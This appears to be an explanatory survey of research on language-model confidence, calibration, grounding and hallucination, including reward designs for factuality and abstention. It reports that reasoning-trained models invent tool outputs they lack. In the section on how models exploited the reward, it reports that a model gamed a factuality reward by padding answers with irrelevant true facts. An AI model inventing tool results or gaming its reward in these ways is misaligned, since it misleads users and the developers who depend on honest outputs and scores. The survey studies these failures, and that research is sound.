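A model's confidence can be useful at one point in a response and misleading at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mix of mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model (SFT), and another was trained using GRPO with a binary reward. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes its own responses and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities on them. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible next tokens.

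They used the model's confidence at the first token, before it reasoned, to predict which problems it would solve. After the reasoning, they took a majority vote among 256 responses to each problem, then repeated the vote with only the most confident tenth of those responses. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among most confident tenth |
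|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The GRPO version had the worst confidence before reasoning and the most useful confidence afterwards. Its AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, worse than chance, because the first token's probabilities were usually more concentrated on problems the model would fail. The signal still contained information, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than any other version's. But a system that used the ranking without reversing it would send the easy problems for extra checking and let the hard ones through. Three of the four benchmarks are very small, but AUROC was even lower, at 0.255, on the fourth, which has 500 problems.

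The researchers stopped generating a response when its confidence dropped below a threshold. On AIME 2024, this raised the SFT version's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens. The GRPO version rose from 21.6% to 25.1% with half the tokens but fell back to 22.9% with 30%. Early in the GRPO version's responses, right and wrong attempts looked equally confident, so a strict threshold cut off correct ones. The distilled version's problem came later in its responses, when wrong ones became more confident than correct ones.

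Li and colleagues therefore tried using confidence only from the part of each response where it was reliable. The GRPO version's vote improved slightly, to 63.3%, when it used the last 40% of each response. The distilled version reached 55.0% using the first 60%, which was still below its ordinary majority vote. They chose these parts using AIME 2024, which was also one of the four tests.

The result for finished responses seems to conflict with the decline that Wang and colleagues found. Using confidence to choose among the model's answers barely helped before GRPO, but added more than five points afterward. The two teams measured different things, since perplexity depends on the probability of the tokens the model wrote, while concentration depends on the whole set of likely candidates. They also started from different models, and Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from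 the reference model, while Li and colleagues kept a small one. Neither team varied these choices, so the cause of the conflict is unknown.

### Better stated confidence

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from confidence that models state in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models of the same size, about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six question sets and placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The paper's main tables give identical results on every test for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which is probably an error. Without those two, the count is 21 of 24.

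Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for facts, and reasoning adds little accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 72% correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 73%, but ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.042. Higher accuracy cannot explain that improvement. The instruction-tuned model had put more than 80% of its answers in the confidence ranges around 85% and 95%, while the reasoning model spread its confidence more widely. AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782, so the reasoning model's confidence mostly became closer to its accuracy and only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In another pair, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, AUROC rose more, from 0.675 to 0.777.

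Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked for its answer and confidence again. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 70% and 73%, but confidence changed:

| Reasoning supplied | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the final review of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
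| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives and backtracking mattered most. Without the expressions of doubt, the model stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time. This made it overconfident, but the two values separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original range had.

Models without reasoning training also improved when the prompt included three examples of this slower style of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Much of the benefit therefore comes from writing out the reasoning rather than from lasting changes made by training. Forcing the models to continue reasoning after they had finished did not consistently improve calibration.

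### What reinforcement learning adds

A comparison can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning only if both models write out their reasoning. Yoon and colleagues tested such a pair, as did Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) in *Thinking Out Loud*. Skywork made OR1-Preview by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had learned to reason by imitation, with reinforcement learning. The first two rows below come from Yoon and colleagues and the rest from Zeng and colleagues.

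| Questions | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.042 → 0.052 | 0.782 → 0.795 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | 0.195 → 0.219 | 0.749 → 0.759 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.611 → 0.615 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 0.483 → 0.442 | 0.769 → 0.789 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.217 → 0.174 | 0.798 → 0.790 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.813 → 0.928 |
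| LiveBench-Reasoning (logic puzzles) | 0.152 → 0.074 | 0.777 → 0.876 |

Reinforcement learning did not generally make this model's stated confidence less accurate. Its confidence became much better at separating correct from incorrect answers in competition mathematics and logic puzzles, and hardly changed in this respect on the factual and science questions. Calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others. This is only one model, but the result is better evidence about the training than a comparison between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one.

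Zeng and colleagues found that the imitation stage before reinforcement learning made stated confidence more accurate in mathematics and science but not on factual questions. On SimpleQA, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.623 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 0.702 in the distilled model. In the 14-billion-parameter versions, it rose from 0.625 to 0.719, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 0.705.

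Part of the rise could come from the distilled models answering questions that the instruction-tuned models had declined. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model declined 2,492 questions and the distilled one only 76. But among questions that all the 14-billion-parameter versions attempted, the error rose from 0.598 to 0.692 with distillation, so the extra questions don't explain the whole rise.

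Yoon and colleagues had found the opposite on factual questions with the same pair of 32-billion-parameter models. Question difficulty is a likely reason for the difference. On TriviaQA, the distilled model was right 73% of the time and rarely stated a confidence below 55%, so its narrow range of high confidence values matched its accuracy well. On SimpleQA, it was right on only 7% of the questions it attempted. A model that seldom expresses serious doubt will look calibrated on TriviaQA and badly overconfident on SimpleQA.

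### Overconfident compared with what?

Some apparently contrary findings use a different standard of comparison. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reasoning models often state more than 85% confidence, particularly when they are wrong. A model can be this confident and still be less overconfident than its predecessor. The paper also reports that overconfidence increased with deeper reasoning. This is harder to reconcile with Yoon and colleagues' finding that calibration improved as each response progressed. When the models reviewed their own reasoning, calibration improved in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

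Comparing ECE across models can also make the more accurate model look better calibrated than it is. On the AIME problems, ECE fell from 0.752 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 0.240 in the distilled model, while accuracy rose from 10% to 66%. If both models were overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence must have risen from about 85% to 90%, and ECE fell because accuracy rose much more. AUROC also rose, from 0.695 to 0.813, so part of the improvement was real. Yang and colleagues designed their reweighting to remove the part that comes from accuracy alone.

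Two papers that propose new training methods describe overconfidence as a general result of RLVR. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, attribute it to a conflict between the updates that raise accuracy and those that reduce calibration error. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained this way mostly state the same few confidence values, whether their answers are right or wrong. This would limit how well stated confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, even if average confidence matched accuracy.

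A model may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested reasoning models on factual questions. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178 on questions like those used for training and 0.542 on other sets. A probe applied between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer was much better calibrated. The paper also cites Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer will be right.

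## Does reasoning training weaken grounding, and can grounding be rewarded?

Grounding can fail in several ways, and each needs a different check. For example, the pharmacist's dosing guide sets the dose at 10 mg per kilogram. A model might summarise the guide and write 15 mg, an error that anyone holding the guide can catch. It might state a maximum daily dose and cite a real national guideline that contains no such figure. To catch that, someone has to find the guideline and read it. Or it might claim to have found the child's weight in hospital records it has no access to. To catch that, someone has to check which tools the model had.

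Reasoning affects these failures to different degrees, and the evidence that it makes them worse is strongest for invented tools and much weaker for summaries and citations.

### Invented tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built a test from 296 tools to check whether a model says so when it lacks the tool a request requires. In the no-tool version, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has none. In the wrong-tool version, the user describes a task and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each reply invented a tool or misused the one available.

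The researchers then used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that require tools. One had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward and other settings were the same.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, wrong tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
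| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination comes more from the reasoning step than from reinforcement learning in general. But training also doubled the reasoning version's score on the tool tasks, while the score of the version that didn't reason rose by about a quarter. Some of the reasoning version's extra hallucination could come from having learned more thoroughly that calling a tool is rewarded.

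A general decline in following instructions does not explain the result. The reasoning version's score on IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Its score on a separate test of multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5, even though it had become worse at detecting when it had no tools.

Training on GSM8K alone, with no tool practice, also raised hallucination, as described earlier. Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after that training, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 in all layers for mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. Training on mathematics therefore changed how the model processed tool requests, though Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish why it hallucinated more.

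Other ways of adding reasoning had less consistent effects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason by imitation, hallucinated on 74.3% of the no-tool requests, about twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised the rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, about four more replies out of 296. With the wrong tool available, thinking mode raised it from 36.2% to 56.8%. The prompt for that test told reasoning models to think and then call functions, which may itself have encouraged a call.

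With thinking switched on, Qwen3 also hallucinated far less on the no-tool requests than the older Qwen2.5 did without reasoning training. Other differences in how the two models were developed mattered more on that test than whether the model reasoned.

### What the attempted fixes cost

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that reasons before calling tools. Telling it not to use tools the prompt did not provide barely helped, lowering its no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Simple reminders helped much more on questions with missing information.

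The other remedy was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In some pairs the tool was missing, and an acknowledgment of this was preferred over invented tool output. Other pairs had an available tool and favored using it over declining, so the model could not succeed by always declining. DPO lowered the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the wrong-tool rate to 71.4%, but the score on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. That drop was about half of the model's gain from reinforcement learning, and the model still hallucinated more than it had before that training.

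The paper describes this as a fundamental trade-off in which reducing hallucination unavoidably reduces usefulness. Tests of two fixes on one 7-billion-parameter model are too little evidence for such a strong conclusion. Both fixes came after reinforcement learning had already taught the model to hallucinate, and Yin and colleagues list new reward designs among the methods they did not try.

### Keeping to a supplied document

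Summarisation is a simpler test because the model is given all the information it needs. Since 2023, the search company Vectara has run a leaderboard that measures how often models add or contradict facts when they summarise a document. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported in early 2025 that the reasoning model did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart. Vectara produced these scores with its own detection model, HHEM.

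In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues developed a different judge, FaithJudge, because of limitations in hallucination detection. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents and gives them to the model to answer from. FaithJudge is a language model that is given examples of human-annotated hallucinations before it judges a response.

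Under this judge, three reasoning models had the lowest hallucination rates among the selected results in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025): Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3% of responses), Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and the May 2025 version of R1 (9.8%). GPT-4o hallucinated in 15.9% of responses and Llama 3.3 70B in 16.4%. However, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at 12.5%, did slightly worse than the non-reasoning GPT-4.1, at 11.9%.

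These results show that reasoning models are not always worse at keeping to a document. They don't overturn the earlier comparison, because the poster's list leaves out DeepSeek-V3 and uses a later version of R1. The models also differ in age, size and developer, so the ranking cannot show that reasoning improved the best ones.

Vectara has since introduced a larger and harder set of documents to test models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates on the new set are not comparable with rates on the old one, even if both appear under the name "Vectara leaderboard".

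A model can also avoid most errors in a summary by claiming almost nothing, as in "The document discusses dosing." FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), prevents this by disqualifying responses that do not address the user's request before judging whether the document supports them. Google DeepMind (2025) later made grounding one of four benchmarks in the FACTS suite, which has 3,513 public examples and a private set held by Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform. The overall FACTS Score averages all four benchmarks, including a test of facts recalled from memory. A model could therefore raise its overall score by memorising more facts while getting worse at keeping to documents, so only the separate grounding score is relevant here.

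### Citations that do not support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests citations in conversation. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three turns. Every question asks the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

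For the three subjects other than programming, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and checked five claims from each reply. Their judge, built on GPT-5 mini, searches the web and can read whole documents, including PDFs. It checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim, and a claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One example cites the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. This claim would pass if the judge checked only that the source exists.

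Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. If it finds even one, it counts the whole reply as a hallucination.

Web search lowered the average rate for both of the strongest models tested:

| Hallucination rate, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
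| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

With search, hallucination rates fell most on research and medicine, but rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming. The averages combine the share of bad claims in three subjects with the share of bad replies in the fourth, so the headline figure of 30% is not strictly the share of claims that are hallucinated.

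On the research questions, search greatly reduced invented references but left many unsupported claims. GPT-5.2's share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, the unsupported share fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The models often could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they could cite papers they couldn't read. Fan, Delsad and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference between the models' results. Citing an easier source is a legitimate way to stay grounded, though a researcher may still want the paper.

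These figures depend on the judge, and judging whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking that a paper exists. On more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about support. The annotators agreed with each other about support 92.5% of the time.

Reasoning often helped in this test. Thinking lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's was about the same with thinking (76.8%) as without (75.8%). More reasoning did not bring steady gains. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every level of effort, but the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. When answers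 get longer and the rate stays constant, users have more false claims to find.

In subjects that require citations, hallucination increased as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. The model was treating its own earlier mistakes as established facts. In programming, the hallucination rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

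These results may differ from those of *The Reasoning Trap* because the studies changed different things. Fan, Delsad and colleagues mostly compared modes of large commercial models whose developers had also trained them for honesty and tool use. Yin and colleagues trained a small model on a narrow reward and found that it got worse. A developer could see both results in one project if a reward for reasoning weakened grounding and later training restored it.

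### Turning claims into a reward

A program can check the answer to a sum by comparing two numbers, but an answer of several paragraphs may contain 40 claims, some true and some false. To reward grounding, developers split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each, and combine the results into a single score.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) first measured existing models with VeriScore, a tool that extracts the checkable claims from long answers, searches the web and uses a language model to judge whether the results support each claim. On average across six sets of questions, the search results supported 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims and 44.7% of R1's. They supported 51.4% of claims from Qwen 2.5 32B and 38.3% from QwQ, a reasoning model of the same size. QwQ partly made up for this by giving more supported facts per answer than Qwen 2.5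 32B (27.3 against 21.9), but R1 gave fewer than V3.

Strictly, this test measures factuality. The models answered from memory, without the search results, so a true claim could count as supported without being grounded in any text given to the model. The same procedure measures grounding if the judge compares the claims with the documents given to the model.

As a reward, the obvious choice is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. But a model can get perfect precision by making one safe claim and stopping. Chen and colleagues therefore used a reward with up to three parts:

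reward = F/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × (1 if the answer is better than the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims and F is the number that the evidence supports. The first part is precision with a small adjustment. The second, weighted by a, rewards detail. The third, weighted by b, rewards relevance, judged by whether a language model prefers the answer to the one the model gave before training. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

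Three possible answers show how the first two parts work, using natural logarithms and a = 0.1:

| Answer | Precision, F/T | F/(T + 1) | With the detail term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 30 claims, 27 supported | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.20 |

Under plain precision, the single-claim answer ties for first place. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which also makes that answer score poorly. The ten-claim answer still ranks above one with nearly three times as many true facts. The detail term reverses that order, so the answer with more true facts ranks higher despite its three false claims.

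### How models exploited the reward

A simpler method did shorten answers. Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each question, then fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest precision. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

They then applied GRPO to the fine-tuned model with different versions of the reward. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answers were more helpful than the original Llama's.

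| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant in this experiment. It did not make them empty, perhaps because of the adjusted denominator. Adding only the detail term raised both factual measures to their best or nearly their best values but made the answers worse. When an early version of the model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to talk about immigration law and then listed many true facts about it, all of which counted towards the reward.

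The relevance term stopped most of this. Chen and colleagues' main model uses it without a detail term, and its precision is still 23 points above the original model's. A large detail term brings the problem back. At a = 0.1, the model supplied almost twice as many facts as the original, but GPT-4o preferred its answers less than half the time.

VeriScore originally needed about two minutes per answer, which is far too slow for training that samples thousands of answers. The researchers cut this to below five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

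The main weakness is that no person checked the results. Chen and colleagues used their faster version of VeriScore in training, then ran the final test using the original version with different language models. This reduces the risk that the model learned the quirks of one judge, but both versions extract claims and search for evidence in the same way. If that procedure tends to pass vague claims, for example, a model could learn to write them and score well on both versions.

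### Combining claims with correctness

Chen and colleagues checked only the final answer. A reasoning model may also make false statements before reaching a correct answer, and a binary reward reinforces those statements too. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) addresses this problem on questions that require several facts. A language model judges whether the available evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning, and the reward combines these judgments with the correctness of the answer. The reasoning model therefore gets useful feedback even when all its answers to a question are wrong.

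Checking every sentence could also discourage useful exploration. If a model writes "perhaps it was 1972" and then rejects that date, the first statement is unsupported but still useful. Yoon and colleagues' experiments suggested that considering alternatives improved calibration more than any other part of reasoning, so a reward that suppresses it might improve grounding but worsen calibration.

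*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, so it does not need to search during training. A longer answer can cover more of the checklist, which encourages padding, so the method also penalizes length and rewards quality and format.

Whatever the reward measures, GRPO applies it to the whole response, so if a response contains nine supported claims and one invented one, the update pushes all ten in the same direction. *FARCA* (2026) identifies this and errors by the judge as central problems. An earlier method, KnowRL, splits the reasoning into individual facts but combines the verdicts on them into one reward for the whole response. *FARCA* tries to assign credit to the relevant parts of the response and to account for how reliable each verdict is. It reports better factuality with strong reasoning performance.

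### Training a search agent to stop

Unlike the models above, a search agent can look for evidence and decline to answer if it finds none. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained this behaviour with abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL). Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers questions that require several facts. It searches a copy of Wikipedia, receives five passages at a time and can take up to 20 turns. It then gives an answer with citations or replies "not enough information".

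A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The reward for abstaining depends on the question, and the method sets it in three steps.

The method estimates each question's difficulty from the success rate p of an agent trained without any reward for abstaining. It raises any p below 5% to 5% so that the agent keeps trying to answer very hard questions.

**Setting the base reward.** Abstaining is easier than carrying out a long search, so an agent tends to learn it too readily. To counter this, the method uses a "courage" factor c between 0 and 1:

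base reward for abstaining = 1 − p^c

| Estimated success rate p | Base reward, c = 1 | Base reward, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Since answering earns p on average, an agent at c = 1 should answer when its chance of success is above 50%. At c = 0.2, the break-even point drops to about 25%. (Zhang and colleagues compare the rewards using p^c for answering as well, but a correct answer still earns only 1 point, so its average is p.)

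The method also corrects rewards across the whole batch, using the average base reward as the target share of questions on which the agent should abstain. The reward for abstaining falls towards −1 if the agent abstains more often than the target, and rises towards 1 if it abstains less often. For example, if the target is 20% and a question has a base reward of 0.21, abstaining on that question earns −0.39 when the agent abstains 60% of the time and 0.61 when it abstains 10% of the time. The method smooths these changes over successive batches so that chance variation does not keep moving the target.

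A further reward scores citations. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, judges whether the cited passages contain all the facts needed for the answer, and subtracts points for irrelevant passages. Without that deduction, the agent could score well by citing every passage it found. GRPO puts each score on the same scale within a group of 16 attempts. It then adds the scores with weights of 2 for the outcome, 3 for complete citations and −1 for irrelevant ones, so citing the right evidence counts more in the update than getting the answer right.

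### What AWA-RL achieved

In the main experiment, the agent first learned to search by imitating 5,000 successful examples from gpt-oss-120b. It then trained on 5,000 questions with GRPO. The results are averages over three sets of questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
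| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 75.0% |
| AWA-RL, c = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, c = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 73.8% |

With c = 0.2, the agent's rate of correct answers fell by 2.3 points and its rate of wrong answers fell by 15.7. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same error rate but a correct-answer rate four points lower, so adjusting the reward to each question did more than make the agent cautious. The advantage was smaller when the agent abstained more. At c = 1, AWA-RL's correct-answer rate was two points higher than with a fixed reward of 0.6, but its error rate was also nearly two points higher.

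Zhang and colleagues call c = 0.2 the best setting because it has the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when answering, 58.5% compared with 55.6% for the agent with no reward for abstaining. If each error lost a point, c = 1 would be better, with a net score of 29.9 per hundred questions compared with 25.0 for c = 0.2, and a fixed reward of 0.6 would come close at 29.7. The best setting therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalized.

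Adding unanswerable questions to training worked badly here, although it had worked well for Shi and colleagues in mathematics. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent that had first imitated successful searches abstained on only 1.8% of the test questions, while one that skipped the imitation stage abstained on 52.2%. The 1.8% result resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that a reward can't reinforce abstention in a model that no longer abstains. Agents that skipped imitation were also fragile under a fixed reward, and even 0.05 for abstaining made one abstain almost every time. With AWA-RL at c = 0.2, such an agent avoided that collapse, abstaining on 24.6% of questions and getting 45.9% right.

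The choice of training questions may have limited what the agent could learn. To make training efficient, the researchers removed questions that the agent had always answered correctly or always answered wrongly in a trial. Under a binary reward, the agent learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, but once abstaining earns some reward, those questions are among the clearest opportunities to practise abstaining.

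AWA-RL also rewards abstention according to how often an earlier agent succeeded on the question, regardless of what the current search has found. Two attempts at the same question in one batch receive the same reward for abstaining, even if one retrieved passages containing the answer and the other found nothing. The citation reward favours answers with evidence, but Zhang and colleagues' main results count only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so an agent that recalled a correct answer from memory after a failed search would count as a success.

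## Do the most capable models guess more?

Most of the experiments that controlled the training used small models. AA-Omniscience compares the much larger leading commercial models on specialist questions that they must answer from memory. Artificial Analysis, the company where Jackson and colleagues developed the test, released a revised version in October 2026.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, so about 12 of every 100 answers are wrong. The model therefore errs on about 12 of the 21 questions it does not get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

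Other models have far lower hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have a rate of 4%. Neither is in the top three for net score, so each scores at most 64. At a 4% hallucination rate, that means each answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly.

LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, ranks third at 8%. Accuracy and abstention vary separately, and Fable 5.2 has the best net score because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it guesses on more than half of the rest.

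How much a model gains by abstaining depends on the scoring. To match Fable 5.2's net score, a model with a 4% hallucination rate would need an accuracy of about 68%. Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, where accuracy counts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Under that formula, the same model would need an accuracy of only about 52% to match Fable 5.2, and a program that always abstained would earn a third of the points available for this test.

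If each error subtracted nine points, as it might for the pharmacist's doses, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 per hundred questions, worse than if it abstained every time. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would score above zero as long as its accuracy was above 26%.

### OpenAI's results for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5

Concern that better reasoning models guess more grew in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. The system card, OpenAI's report on the models' safety tests, included results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

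| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that OpenAI calculated both rates as shares of all the questions. If so, o3 answered many questions that o1 left unanswered, with 12 percentage points more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true ones and more false ones. It attributed o4-mini's errors partly to the model's small size, since smaller models know less about the world.

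All three are reasoning models, so the table cannot show the effect of adding reasoning training to a model that had none. The results could reflect a larger amount of such training, but OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5's thinking version than for o3, on prompts typical of ChatGPT's users and with web browsing on. Three months later, GPT-5 had one of the higher hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The two results are compatible because a model that can look things up makes fewer errors on everyday questions, even if it guesses when asked for an obscure fact from memory.

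### A year of AA-Omniscience

When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, only three models gave more correct answers than wrong ones: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The most accurate models were Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had hallucination rates more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. (The announcement gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another.) Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates.

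Larger models tended to know more without being less likely to guess. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was lower, at 51%. The best model varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It led despite a hallucination rate of 88% because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's.

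Later models on the original question set followed different paths. In the table, some of the figures are calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

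The hallucination rate rose by half from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, while the share of wrong answers fell. Fable 5.1 is more likely to guess on questions it can't answer correctly, but there are fewer of those questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Fable 5's record score in June 2026 to high accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate.

The two rates are also calculated on different sets of questions. Claude 4.1 Opus failed to answer 64% of the questions correctly and Fable 5.1 only 33%, and the questions the stronger model failed to answer correctly may be unusually likely to produce confident mistakes in any model. A fair comparison of how often the two models guess instead of declining would need to use questions that both got wrong or declined, much as Yang and colleagues compared calibration on matched questions.

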